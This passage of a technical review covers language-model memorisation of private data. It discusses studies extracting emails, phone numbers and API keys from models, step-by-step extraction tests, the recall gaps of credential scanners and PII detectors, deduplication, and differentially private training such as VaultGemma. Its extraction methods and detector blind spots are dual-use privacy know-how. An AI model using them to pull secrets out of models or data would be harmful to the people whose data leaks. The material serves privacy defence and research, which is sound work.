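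Many passages were extractable in all three conditions, especially with longer openings. Others were close to the threshold, and adding a document made some of them extractable and stopped others from being extracted. Added documents prevented more extractions than they enabled. Even so, a tester who uses only bare openings will miss the passages that are extractable only with an added document, even if the overall leakage rate looks low.

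### The case against alarm

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that many apparent leaks are good guesses from clues in the prompt. A model that sees the name Maria Lopez and her employer's web address can produce a correct email address without having memorised it. To measure such clues, they compute

overlap = length of the longest run of characters shared by prompt and item ÷ length of the item

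so that 0 means no shared characters and 1 means that the prompt already contains the whole item. They make some adjustments for email addresses and phone numbers.

Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models in 32 languages. Given the text before each item, the largest model completed 527 email addresses, about 1% of those tested, and 118 phone numbers, about 0.2%. The average overlap between the prompt and the email address was 0.90 when the model got the address right and 0.50 when it didn't. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18, and many successes came from prompts containing a fax number that differed by one or two digits. When the researchers kept only prompts with few clues to the answer, success fell to almost zero in every language. Prompts that gave a person's name and asked for the email address worked at most 0.06% of the time.

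Subramani and colleagues did not control for clues in the prompt, so the model may have guessed some of the email addresses they counted. That would help explain why email addresses came out so much more often than phone numbers. Guessing is a much weaker explanation for credentials, because the characters of an API key are random apart from a fixed opening, and they can't be inferred from the surrounding code unless the file contains another copy. Canary tests also avoid this problem, because every alternative follows the same prompt.

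A model may have memorised an address that it could also have guessed, so leaving guessable addresses out of a test doesn't show which of them it has memorised. The difference matters for removal, because deleting an address from the training data won't stop a model that is guessing it from the person's name and employer.

Niloofar Mireshghallah and Tianshi Li make a different objection in *Position*, cited earlier for its count of leaked keys in a web archive. They accept that models memorise text but think verbatim reproduction of it, often from public sources, gets far too much attention. Of 1,322 privacy papers from 2016 to 2025, 92% dealt with memorised training data or cryptographic protection for chats. Less than 8% dealt with AI agents that leak what they have access to, models that infer personal traits from innocuous text, or tools that gather scattered details about someone. In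 one of their examples, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of a person's cat in a comment inside a web page's code. Pets' names are common answers to password-recovery questions, and the tool did not need to have memorised anything to find this one.

The low disclosure rates in ordinary use of OLMo fit this view, as does the fact that everything extracted from GPT-2 came from public web pages. But GPT-2 still reproduced the contents of some pages that had since disappeared from the web. The argument is also weaker for a model fine-tuned on private emails or patient records, because outsiders may have no other way to get the text. And a count of papers shows what researchers study, not how much harm each problem causes.

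Even if both objections are right, the risk for credentials is real. One working key leaked in a million answers may cause serious damage, while the same rate hardly matters for guessable office email addresses. The tests behind this dispute provide very little evidence about contextual secrets, because they search for exact strings.

### Exact wording, paraphrases and ideas

A model can reveal the same secret at three levels of similarity to the original wording. The confidential memo quoted earlier contains such a secret: "We close the northern plant in March unless the bank extends the loan."

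- Verbatim memorisation: the model reproduces the sentence.
- Paraphrase memorisation: the model writes that the northern factory will shut in spring if refinancing fails.
- Idea memorisation: asked which of the company's sites a supplier should worry about, the model picks the northern plant and mentions its debts. It never states the plan, but its answer depends on it.

A competitor could use exact text, a paraphrase or the underlying idea, but all the extraction counts in this section are for exact text. Luo and colleagues distinguish between completing a passage and recovering a detail from its owner's name, but the detail is still an exact email address or phone number. The nearest evidence on paraphrase is the experiment with reworded biographies described earlier, which covers only short facts about invented people. Idea memorisation has hardly been measured.

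One reason is that a paraphrased secret has no single probability to look up. The chance that a model reveals it after a given prompt is

P(revealed | prompt) = Σ P(w | prompt)

where the sum runs over every wording w that gives the secret away. Nobody can list all of these wordings for a divorce, so the tester has to sample many answers and have someone judge each one. The tester also needs a baseline, because a model asked about a struggling manufacturer might mention plant closures and debt without having seen the memo.

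Models can also combine memorised pieces into something false. GPT-2 produced a news article about a real murder from 2013 but attributed the killing to a victim of a 2016 nightclub shooting. A search for exact matches would find the memorised fragments but miss the false accusation. Similarly, a model being tested for Alice's secret could attach another person's custody dispute to her name.

### A test for the API key

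The developer from the first section can test fairly rigorously whether the model has memorised the key. No single study has tested this exact sequence of steps, but each step addresses a weakness found in the work above.

1. Collect the lines that come before each copy of the key. Make prompts from the last 10, 40 and 80 tokens, and delete any other copy of the key from them.
2. Run each prompt alone, then with an instruction in front of it, then with an unrelated document in front of it.
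3. Compute the probability of the key after each prompt, and the probabilities of a million random strings in the same format. If none of them beats the key, its exposure is at least about 20 bits.
4. Have the model generate several hundred continuations per prompt, and search them for the key or any long part of it.
5. Repeat everything with a few decoy keys that were never in the training data, to see what scores luck produces.

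An outsider who sees only the model's answers has to skip the third step and loses the most sensitive part of the test.

With 30 prompts, the highest score will probably reach about 5 bits by chance. If the key's highest score stays in that range, like the decoys', and the key never appears in the output, the model shows no detectable preference for it after those prompts. This is strong evidence that the configuration file and similar text will not make the model output the key, but it can't rule out that an untried prompt would. Rabin and colleagues used six prompt designs on the newer OLMo model, and a single design accounted for 21 of the 25 secret-key disclosures, so testing without it would have found only four.

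### A test for Alice's divorce

The specification from the previous section defines which statements to look for, from "Alice is getting divorced" to "Alice is single now". The test also needs several kinds of prompt and a good baseline.

1. Measure the probability of each original message after the messages that came before it. Do the same with Alice's name replaced by a thousand others throughout.
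2. Write perhaps 40 questions that identify this particular Alice without mentioning marriage trouble. Some should be direct ("Is Alice married?") and others indirect ("Who should be invited with Alice to the company dinner?"). A question that mentions custody or lawyers gives the answer away.
3. Sample 300 answers to each question.
4. Ask the same questions about 20 invented people with similar jobs and families. If possible, also put them to a model that has never seen the messages, such as the version from before fine-tuning.
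5. Have a person mark each answer against the list of statements without knowing whether it is about Alice or an invented person. A model can do the marking if it runs on the tester's own machines, since the answers may contain the secret.

The comparison in the fourth step matters most, because divorce is common and a model may guess it. If 12 of 300 answers say that Alice's marriage has ended and the average for the invented people is 11, the test gives no evidence that the model has memorised anything about her. If the figure for Alice is 90, the model has almost certainly memorised something about her.

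The number of samples limits what a clean result can show. If each answer has a chance p of revealing the divorce, the chance that none of 300 answers reveals it is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 1%. A tester who gets no revealing answers in 300 can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate for that question is under 1%. At a rate just under 1%, someone who asked 100 times would still have a better than even chance of learning about the divorce. The result also applies only to the wording and surrounding text that the tester used. The model may still have stored information about Alice's marriage, and a question nobody thought to ask might bring it out.

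## Cleaning the training data

Extraction tests need a trained model, whose weights may already contain the secret. Anyone who still has the training text can look for the secret there and remove it before training. Data sanitisation usually starts with pattern matching for fixed formats and a randomness check for keys. It then uses taggers to find names, and language models to find items that can be recognised only from the surrounding text. Someone then has to mask, delete or rewrite what these tools find.

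A detector's recall is the share of real secrets that it finds, and its precision is the share of the items it flags that are real secrets. Low recall leaves secrets in the training data, and low precision damages harmless text.

### Patterns for keys and passwords

Many services issue keys with a fixed prefix, a fixed length and a limited set of characters. A credential scanner searches text for strings that match a list of such formats. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) names TruffleHog, Gitleaks and Shhgit among the common tools. They are mainly used to catch developers' mistakes in code repositories, but they also work on other text.

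Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, ran TruffleHog on the December 2024 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages widely used for training. The scan found 11,908 working credentials on 2.76 million of the archive's 2.67 billion pages. Of these, 63% appeared on more than one page, and one key appeared 57,029 times.

Leon's employer makes TruffleHog and benefits from a high count, but the count includes only credentials that the relevant service accepted, which leaves little room for exaggeration. If anything, the count is too low, because TruffleHog misses keys in formats it isn't built to detect.

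How many credentials a scanner misses depends heavily on the text. *IssueGuard* (2026) tested scanners on GitHub issue reports, in which programmers describe faults and sometimes accidentally paste in a key. TruffleHog found 94% of the secrets and Gitleaks 90%, but about half of their alarms were false. A language model fine-tuned for the task found 93%, and only 8% of its alarms were false, partly because it ignored placeholder values. Flagging placeholders matters much less when cleaning training data than when a programmer has to dismiss each alarm, because masking a placeholder loses almost nothing.

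*Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) found lower recall on two test collections of 400 credentials each. Gitleaks found 80% of the credentials in one and 90% in the other, and TruffleHog found 60% in both. The paper uses these figures to explain where the tools differ, not to rank them. Gitleaks missed keys followed by any of eight characters, out of sixteen that commonly follow keys in real code. TruffleHog found two thirds of the credentials that stood alone in a file and all of those in files that contained several.

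Once a scanner has found a key in one place, a plain text search for that exact string will find the other copies, whatever characters surround them. Most of the credentials in Common Crawl appeared on several pages, so this simple step could find many copies that the scanner missed.

Credentials seem to be harder to detect in finished web pages than in source code. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) collected 194 credentials from the pages of one organisation's web applications and ran nine scanners on them. The best scanner that examines only the text found 36.6%, the best that also considers how the page runs found 77.8%, and all nine missed 13.9%. These rates may not hold elsewhere, because the organisation relied heavily on Microsoft's cloud service and Gorijala acknowledges a conflict of interest as a tool developer. Some of the missed credentials were encrypted, with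 the decryption key in the same file, so a model trained on such a page would, like the scanners, receive only the encrypted form.

### Randomness checks

A key from a little-known service may match no pattern on the list, but it still looks random. Scanners can measure this with Shannon entropy, a score in bits per character:

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

where p(c) is the share of the string's characters that are c. A string that repeats one character scores 0. A random 32-character key drawn from sixteen possible digits scores about 3.6 on average, slightly below the maximum of 4 because some digits come up more often than others.

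The check works poorly on short strings and on passwords that people choose themselves. "Sunshine42" scores 3.1 bits, while the ordinary word "background" scores 3.3, the highest possible for ten characters, because no letter in it repeats. Any threshold low enough to catch the password also flags the word. Gorijala combines the score with known key formats and with the label next to a value, since a string that follows "password =" is suspicious even if it scores low.

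Most false alarms come from harmless random strings, such as file checksums and software version identifiers. Masking them does little harm to a language model, because random strings contain no patterns that would help it predict other text. The check is useless for finding details of a divorce or a business plan, since these are written in ordinary words.

### Names, addresses and oddly written numbers

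Taggers, also called named entity recognisers, mark the people, places and organisations in a text. Many personal-data detectors combine a tagger with patterns for items such as phone numbers.

In *An Agentic Workflow for Detecting Personally Identifiable Information in Crash Narratives*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one such detector, Microsoft's Presidio, on 500 accident descriptions written by Wisconsin police officers. They also built a system that uses Presidio for emails and phone numbers and a fine-tuned language model for everything else, with a second model checking the hardest items.

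| Type of item | Presidio: recall | Presidio: precision | Combined system: recall | Combined system: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Phone number | 94% | 88% | 94% | 88% |
| Name | 68% | 51% | 76% | 93% |
| Licence plate or similar identifier | 39% | 8% | 75% | 54% |
| Home address | not tested | not tested | 64% | 100% |

Only three of the descriptions contained an email address and only seven contained a home address, so those rows are weak evidence. The overall pattern is still plausible, because an email address can be recognised from its characters alone, whereas a street address in an accident report may be someone's home or just where two cars collided.

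Detectors can miss even items with a standard format when people write them unusually. In July 2026 the European Commission set out how Google's parent company, Alphabet, must anonymise search data before sharing it with rival search engines. Alphabet applied a Google detector covering 42 types of item, and a second filter that removed queries containing names or words that fewer than 50 signed-in users had searched for. Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Anonymous in Name Only*, examined six months of the filtered data from Ireland and Spain. They still found thousands of oddly written Gmail addresses, some private phone numbers split into groups of digits, and thousands of full names. By combining such details, they identified dozens of private individuals.

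The detector did not recognise the broken-up item, and each piece was common enough to pass the second filter. The researchers note that extra patterns could catch these spellings, but found that such patterns also flagged many harmless queries. English and Spanish are also among the languages that detectors handle best. The study examined search queries rather than training data, but people write just as carelessly in chats and forum posts.

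### Language-model detectors

A detector trained on many examples can use the words around an item as well as its format. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, built a small one in October 2026, using 1.12 million examples from 77 public datasets. It covers twelve types:

- email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses
- bank account numbers, bank routing codes and credit card numbers
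- passport, driving licence, social security and tax numbers
- medical licence numbers and patient numbers

Every one of these is a structured identifier. A name isn't on the list, and neither is a diagnosis or a divorce.

Hsu and Berlin set the detector's sensitivity so that, for each type of information, it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. It then found 99.9% of the email addresses in one benchmark, 90.4% of the phone numbers and 85.4% of the tax numbers. On a second benchmark, it found at least 96.9% of every type tested. It did much worse in some languages, finding all the card, social security and tax numbers in English but only about 65% of those in Hindi and Telugu.

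Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce up to 2.7 million false alarms for each type of identifier in an archive the size of Leon's, if the rate is the same for web pages as for those conversations.

Recall also depends on how secrets are labelled in the benchmark. Hsu and Berlin relabelled both benchmarks using a language model and written definitions. In the first benchmark, the same detector output captured 92% of the social security numbers under the new labels but only 24% under the original ones. The original labels often counted a string as an identifier even when nothing in the sentence indicated what it was.

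Large language models can also search for sensitive information that has no fixed format, if someone specifies what to look for. In one method, a model tries to guess personal attributes from a text, then rewrites the text to prevent those guesses. The version described below covers eight attributes, including age, occupation and relationship status. Alice's divorce would fall under relationship status, but the plan to close the northern plant would not fit any of the eight.

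### Masking, deletion and rewriting

Masking replaces an item with a placeholder or asterisks and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. This suits an API key, because nobody can work out the key from the lines around it. A plain placeholder is better than a fake key in the right format, since Leon points out that invalid keys in training data can also teach models to write credentials directly into code.

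Deletion can remove a sentence, a document or a whole conversation. It is the safest choice when the sensitive information is spread throughout the text, but it also removes everything else in the deleted part. Rewriting keeps more of the content by having a language model paraphrase the text without the sensitive details. The most thorough form of rewriting is to train a model on the private records and replace them with new records that it generates. These resemble the originals, but none has to correspond to a real record.

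Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, compared these methods by trying to recover information about individuals from the cleaned text. One of their datasets was MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, each of which describes a patient. The test had four steps:

1. A language model splits each patient description into separate claims, such as a symptom or a habit.
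2. The attacker receives three of these claims, chosen at random and paraphrased, as if from an acquaintance or social media.
3. A search program finds the cleaned record that best matches the three claims.
4. A language model compares that record with the original, claim by claim, and scores how much of the original information it still conveys.

Scoring by meaning in the last step matters because a record can lose many of its original words and still keep its content. The researchers also measured how useful the cleaned text remained by having a model use it to answer the exam questions.

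| Treatment of the patient descriptions | Information still available | Exam questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 69% |
| Microsoft's Azure tool for removing personal data | 74% | 67% |
| Removal and paraphrase by GPT-4o | 67% | 67% |
| Repeated guessing and rewriting by GPT-4o | 47% | 62% |
| Synthetic text without differential privacy | 48% | 61% |
| Synthetic text with differential privacy | 10% | 42% |
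| Description left out entirely | not applicable | 44% |

The commercial tool thus failed to protect 74% of the information. The attack recovered only 85% from untouched text (first row), so the tool reduced the leakage by 11 percentage points. After the tool cleaned the text, three paraphrased claims still led to the right record 79% of the time.

Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the generator, gave by far the best protection, even at the loosest setting tested. But the model then answered more exam questions correctly with no patient description than with a synthetic one. One synthetic patient was described as having a normal physical examination, and then as having tenderness and a growth in the abdomen.

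The 74% figure probably overstates the harm. Descriptions in exam questions seldom contain names or phone numbers, so a tool that removes identifiers removes little from them. The score also gives every claim the same weight, whether it concerns drug use or normal-sounding lungs. The three claims alone conveyed about 20% of the information, so that part was available without a leak.

The 48% for synthetic text also depends on the setup. The generator received the exam question and its answer as a guide for each new patient, which helped it produce a patient similar to the original. On a second dataset, of real ChatGPT conversations, the generator had no such guide and leakage was only 17%. The Azure tool again left 74%.

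Xin and colleagues attacked the cleaned dataset itself, not a model trained on it. Their results show what cleaning leaves behind for a model to learn, but not how much of it a user could extract, because a user can't search the training records and the model may never memorise most of them. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023), Lukas, Salem and colleagues attacked GPT-2 models fine-tuned on court cases, health records and emails. They concluded that removing personal data before training reduces leakage but doesn't prevent it. They measured leakage of names and structured personal data, so neither study tests whether a model trained on cleaned prose will still reveal a secret like Alice's.

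### Removing repeated text

Developers can deduplicate training data without having to describe the secrets in it, and there is a lot of repeated text to remove. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) found that about half the documents in RedPajama, a large public training corpus, were exact duplicates. The share was over 60% in another corpus, The Pile, partly because its makers repeated some sources on purpose.

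Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, describe three main methods:

- Exact deduplication removes identical documents, or identical passages above a certain length, usually 50 tokens.
- Near-duplicate deduplication removes documents that share most of their short word sequences.
- Semantic deduplication has a model turn each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and removes documents whose numbers are very close.

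The second method usually relies on a score called Jaccard similarity. If A and B are the sets of short sequences in two documents, then

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is 0 for documents with no sequence in common and 1 for documents with the same set. The makers of SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama, removed documents that scored above 0.8 against another document, and this eliminated almost half of the data.

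An API key can remain in the training data after cleaning. A 32-character key takes up at most about 32 tokens, so a search for identical 50-token passages finds it only if the surrounding text matches too. When developers paste the same key into different programs, the search may miss every copy.

Copies that differ slightly are also a problem. In a newer study from January 2026, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, planted 100-token passages in a set of books and trained models on them. Each passage appeared once in its original form and nine times with changes. The researchers measured how reliably they could tell planted passages from similar ones that were not in the books. They then worked out how many exact copies would have had the same effect. For one of the models, GPT-Neo 1.3B, each altered copy counted for this much:

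| Change to the copy | Weight compared with an exact copy |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between 20-token blocks | 0.83 |
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.65 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Two copies with a tenth of their tokens replaced therefore add more to memorisation than one exact copy. The results for replaced tokens were similar in three other models, at 0.60 to 0.65 with 10 replacements and 0.13 to 0.19 with 50. All four models were small by current standards, with roughly one to three billion weights.

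Near-copies are common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues took 100 passages that each appeared about 1,000 times in SlimPajama. They estimated that even after the usual removal of identical 50-token passages, about 2,500 copies per passage would remain that differed by no more than 20 edits. Each of these copies had a weight above 0.3, so if the weights add up, the remaining copies have the effect of more than 750 exact ones. However, the researchers deliberately chose passages that repeat very often, such as a series of encyclopaedia articles about French towns written to the same template, so the estimate is weak evidence of how often private messages have near-copies.

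Paraphrases contributed less to memorisation, though more when they shared more words with the original. The experiment measured memory of the original wording, not of the fact it expressed, so it offers little reassurance about contextual secrets. The experiment with paraphrased biographies described earlier showed that a model can learn a fact from differently worded passages.

Deduplication doesn't remove such passages. Alice's message, Bob's question about custody and Bob's message to Charlie share almost no words, so their Jaccard similarity is close to zero. Semantic deduplication might match Alice's message with Bob's to Charlie, but a setting loose enough to do so would also match thousands of messages about other people's divorces. All forms of deduplication also keep one copy, which is enough to reveal the secret.

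Companies face the same difficulty. In *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, Ntumba (2026) describes a team that uses a chatbot for a confidential project. One person asks it to improve an email, another to rewrite slides and a third to draft talking points. If the chatbot's developer trains on these conversations, each one passes the deduplication filter. A tagger doesn't help either, because confidential business information often has no direct link to a person, as Shilov and colleagues point out.

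### A million credentials

If a training set contains a million credentials, a scanner that finds 99% of them would miss 10,000. None of the scanners above reached 99% recall on every test. The table applies their recall to the same million credentials.

| Scanner and test | Recall | Missed out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical scanner | 99% | 10,000 |
| TruffleHog on GitHub issue reports | 93.9% | about 61,000 |
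| Gitleaks on GitHub issue reports | 90.2% | 98,000 |
| Nine scanners together on finished web pages | 86.1% | 139,000 |
| TruffleHog on the two collections of 400 credentials | 60% | 400,000 |
| Best text-only scanner on finished web pages | 36.6% | 634,000 |

The third line from the bottom shows why adding more scanners helps less than it might seem. Scanners tend to miss the same credentials because they share many of the same patterns and weaknesses. If two scanners each missed 10% of credentials independently, together they would miss only 1%. Even combined, the nine scanners that Gorijala tested missed about one credential in seven.

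At the precision measured on issue reports, TruffleHog would raise about 757,000 false alarms while finding its 939,000 real credentials. Automatic masking can handle that many, but no team could review them all by hand.

A million is a deliberately large figure. Leon found about 12,000 working credentials in an archive of billions of pages. If TruffleHog's recall there was as low as 60%, it missed about 8,000 more. The model won't memorise all the credentials that remain. Cleaning therefore lowers the risk considerably, but a clean scan doesn't prove that a particular key is absent. The owner of a known key can check much more reliably by searching the training data for that exact string.

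### The same steps for Alice's divorce

Pattern matching and randomness checks find nothing in Alice's messages. A tagger finds the names, so "Alice is getting divorced" becomes "[NAME] is getting divorced". This helps because a model can't easily connect the divorce to Alice if her name never appears near it. But other details in the conversation, such as her job or street, may still identify her, and the tagger misses "Did you hear she's getting a divorce?" because it contains no name. Masking every name in a large training set would also keep the model from learning about public figures.

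A language model does better if it is given the earlier specification, with the fact, the known wordings and the implied statements. It can read whole conversations and flag both Alice's message and Bob's question about custody. Bob's message to Charlie is harder to catch if only the two friends know who "she" is. The model will also wrongly flag messages about other people called Alice and harmless talk about divorce law.

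Without the specification, the detector would have to look for anything private, which could be most of the text in a collection of personal messages.

Once someone has found the messages, the best choice is to delete them. Masking leaves the story in place, and a vague rewrite such as "Alice is having a difficult time at home" still hints at it. Deleting both conversations takes almost nothing away from a large training set. It also removes Bob's question, which a search for the word "divorce" would have missed.

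### When to clean first

Cleaning should come first whenever the training text is still available and the secret has a recognisable format. It takes little compute compared with retraining a model, and it works for every later model trained on the same data. A sensible order is to scan for credentials, search for further copies of everything the scanner found, mask them all, and then deduplicate. Deduplicating first could remove the only copy the scanner would have recognised.

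Cleaning the data is also the right first step when the sensitive text comes from a known source. A company that plans to fine-tune a model on its internal documents can leave out the legal department's folder or a private chat channel without having to detect each secret in them. This is crude, but it covers paraphrases, hints and oddly written phone numbers. If the collection is small, people who know the context can also read what remains, and they may recognise that a sentence about the northern plant is confidential even though no detector would.

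When contextual secrets are scattered through a large body of text, cleaning can remove only the passages that someone has already found, and the rest will go into training.

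## Limiting memorisation during training

If cleaning misses a secret, the developer can still limit how much of any one passage the model memorises during training. The most thoroughly studied method is differential privacy, which works without a description of the secret but protects only single records.

### Clipping, noise and the privacy budget

In ordinary training, a program takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the direction to move the weights to make the example's text more probable. The program averages the gradients and moves the weights a little in the average direction. Text that the model predicts badly, such as a random API key, can have a very large gradient, so a single copy may shift the average noticeably.

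DP-SGD, the usual algorithm for differentially private training, limits that shift and then hides it. Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025), in *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*, set out the procedure, which has four steps for each batch:

1. Put each training example into the batch with a small fixed probability, independently of the others.
2. Calculate each example's gradient g separately and clip it by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖). Here ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient and C is the greatest length allowed.
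3. Average the clipped gradients and add random noise to every number in the average. The noise has a standard deviation of σC/B, where B is the batch size and σ sets the amount of noise.
4. Move the weights according to the noisy average.

If the clipping threshold C is 1, clipping shrinks a gradient of length 5 to length 1 and leaves a gradient of length 0.5 unchanged. No single example can move the average gradient by more than C/B, where B is the batch size, and the noise makes it hard to tell whether a particular example was in the batch. The model can still learn grammar because thousands of examples move the weights in the same direction, and their contributions add up while the amount of noise stays the same.

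The guarantee concerns the finished model. A training procedure A is differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of models that training could produce,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Researchers call ε the privacy budget. Every batch uses some of it, and an accounting program tracks the total used. A small ε means strong protection. The second number, δ, is a tiny allowance for cases where the bound fails, and it is zero in pure differential privacy.

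For example, S could be the set of all models that answer "Is Alice married?" by mentioning her divorce. If ε is 2 and δ is 0, training is at most e² (about 7.4) times as likely to produce such a model when one record mentions the divorce as when none does.

### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights that was then the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), states a privacy guarantee for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

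Training took 100,000 updates, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. Batches this large make the noise tolerable. The noise on each weight had a standard deviation of 0.61 times the most that one sequence could move the average. But if just 1% of the sequences in a batch each moved the average that far in the same direction, their combined effect was about 8,400 times the noise's standard deviation. In Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) conclude that private training needs a much smaller model and much larger batches than ordinary training.

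The model lost a good deal of ability. The technical report compares its benchmark scores, in per cent, with those of an ordinary Google model of the same size and an OpenAI model from 2019:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

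Gemma 3 is a newer design, so privacy may not account for the whole gap. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) also compared VaultGemma with a Gemma 2 model that was trained on the same mixture of data but has two billion weights. They had each model write encyclopaedia articles and checked the individual claims. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 and 50.4% for Gemma 3.

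Ramesh and colleagues also found that private training makes models produce false information instead of only leaving out what they haven't learned. The noise added during training spreads probability over more possible next tokens, including ones that make the output false. A hospital that uses the method to keep a patient's diagnosis private could end up with a model that attributes a wrong diagnosis to that patient.

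Google detected no verbatim memorisation in VaultGemma. It gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, and the model never produced the next 50, even when the test allowed small differences. Every earlier Gemma model in the comparison had memorised some passages. Google did not test whether VaultGemma would restate facts from its training data in different words.

No larger model pre-trained privately seems to have appeared since VaultGemma. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software behind VaultGemma, reports private fine-tuning of models with several billion weights, but its only example of private pre-training is VaultGemma.

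### A guarantee for one record, a secret in several

Brown and colleagues object that differential privacy protects individual records, while a person's secrets can span several. A developer may define a record as a word, a sentence, a document or everything one user wrote. Protecting a single sentence hides very little, except perhaps a password. Protecting everything Alice wrote would hide her search history, but it would not hide her divorce if Bob wrote about it too.

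For a secret in k records, the budget grows from ε to kε. With pure differential privacy and ε = 2, the bound loosens very quickly:

| Records containing the secret | Greatest increase in probability | Limit on an outcome that would otherwise have a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | e² ≈ 7.4 times | 0.0007% |
| 3 | e⁶ ≈ 400 times | 0.04% |
| 5 | e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times | 2.2% |
| 7 | e¹⁴ ≈ 1.2 million times | practically none |

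Three is the number of messages that give away Alice's divorce. Seven is the greatest number of times that VaultGemma's training mixture could include the same document, and its guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records. So even a secret that somebody wrote down only once may fall under the last row. (VaultGemma's δ makes its own guarantee slightly weaker than these figures.)

The strength of the bound also depends on how hard the secret is to guess, even though the method ignores the secret's format. The 32-character key from the first section has 2¹²⁸ possible values. Even with 20 copies in the training data, the bound practically rules out a leak, and it becomes meaningless only at about 45 copies. The divorce is much easier to guess. Suppose a model with no information about Alice says in 4% of its answers that her marriage has ended. With one record of the divorce in the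 training data, the bound limits that share to 30%, but with two records the limit rises to 98%.

Differential privacy needs no detector, so it covers an oddly spelled phone number or a hint about custody as well as it covers a labelled password. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, and they also acknowledge that the real leakage is often smaller than the bound allows.

An experiment by Ramesh and colleagues supports the second point. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and repeated some facts more often than others. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of its 15 passes through the data. With ε at 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass before the model learned it. With ε at 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even those it saw 900 times in total, although the formal bound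 gives no guarantee for that many repetitions.

This was a small model tested on only five facts at each level of repetition, and it learned more of them when the batches were much larger. VaultGemma has a smaller ε and still knows many common facts. Sinha and McKenna explain that the model essentially doesn't know a fact that occurred in a single sequence, but can generally supply one that occurred in many. The training therefore protects a message sent once much better than it protects something discussed repeatedly, as reporters discussed the Panama Papers for a year.

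### Choosing a larger record

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic text, recommends protecting at least all of one user's contributions together, because otherwise a model can memorise a bank account number that recurs in that user's messages. Much research still protects smaller units. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) protects each prompt separately, and acknowledges that the protection is weaker for a person who contributes several.

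Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025) go further in *It's My Data Too* and count each email as belonging to its sender and all its recipients. Their method guarantees that the model would come out nearly the same if someone replaced the text of every email a given person had sent or received.

This partly answers the objection. When Alice confides in Bob and Bob tells Charlie, Bob takes part in every message about the divorce, so protecting all of Bob's messages protects Alice's secret at the full strength of ε. But if Charlie then tells a fourth friend, no one person has taken part in every message. Covering them all requires protecting two people's messages, which doubles the privacy budget. The same happens if Alice also texts Charlie herself.

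The method has practical drawbacks. Training can use only a limited number of messages per person, so the developer has to choose a subset in which nobody exceeds the limit. Finding the largest such subset is too slow for big collections. The paper instead uses a simple approximation, which favours messages with few recipients and so tends to discard group conversations. The method also needs a record of who sent what to whom, which email has but pages copied from the web usually lack.

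Brown and colleagues say that the ideal is to protect each secret, however many records it spans, but that this requires knowing where the secret begins and ends. The method in *Hush!* relies on users to list the secrets, identify which examples contain each one, and specify how much protection each needs. The algorithm then limits how often each secret enters training. In experiments, this needed about an eighth as much noise as running DP-SGD on the whole dataset and lowered the model's test loss by about 7.5%. The authors consider the list to be perhaps the hardest part and did not test how to compile it, since nobody can publish a dataset of real secrets. An earlier method, in *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022), also protects only text that somebody has marked as secret.

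An organisation can therefore protect its secrets with much smaller trade-offs if it can list them. The list is easy to make for an API key, but for Alice it would require the full specification from earlier and a search for every message that fits it.

### Diluting secrets and placing them early

Wei and colleagues, who trained the *Hubble* models introduced in the first section, suggest two less demanding measures, neither of which offers a guarantee. One is to make sensitive passages a smaller share of the training text, which they found makes a model memorise them less. They tested models with one billion and eight billion weights, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens with passages planted up to 256 times each. The larger models memorised passages after fewer repetitions.

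The team also trained six one-billion-weight models with the planted passages included during only part of training. When the passages appeared only in the first quarter, the final model had not memorised them, because it gradually forgot them during the rest of training. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorised more than if they had been spread evenly. Wei and colleagues therefore advise developers to dilute sensitive data in a larger corpus and place it early in training.

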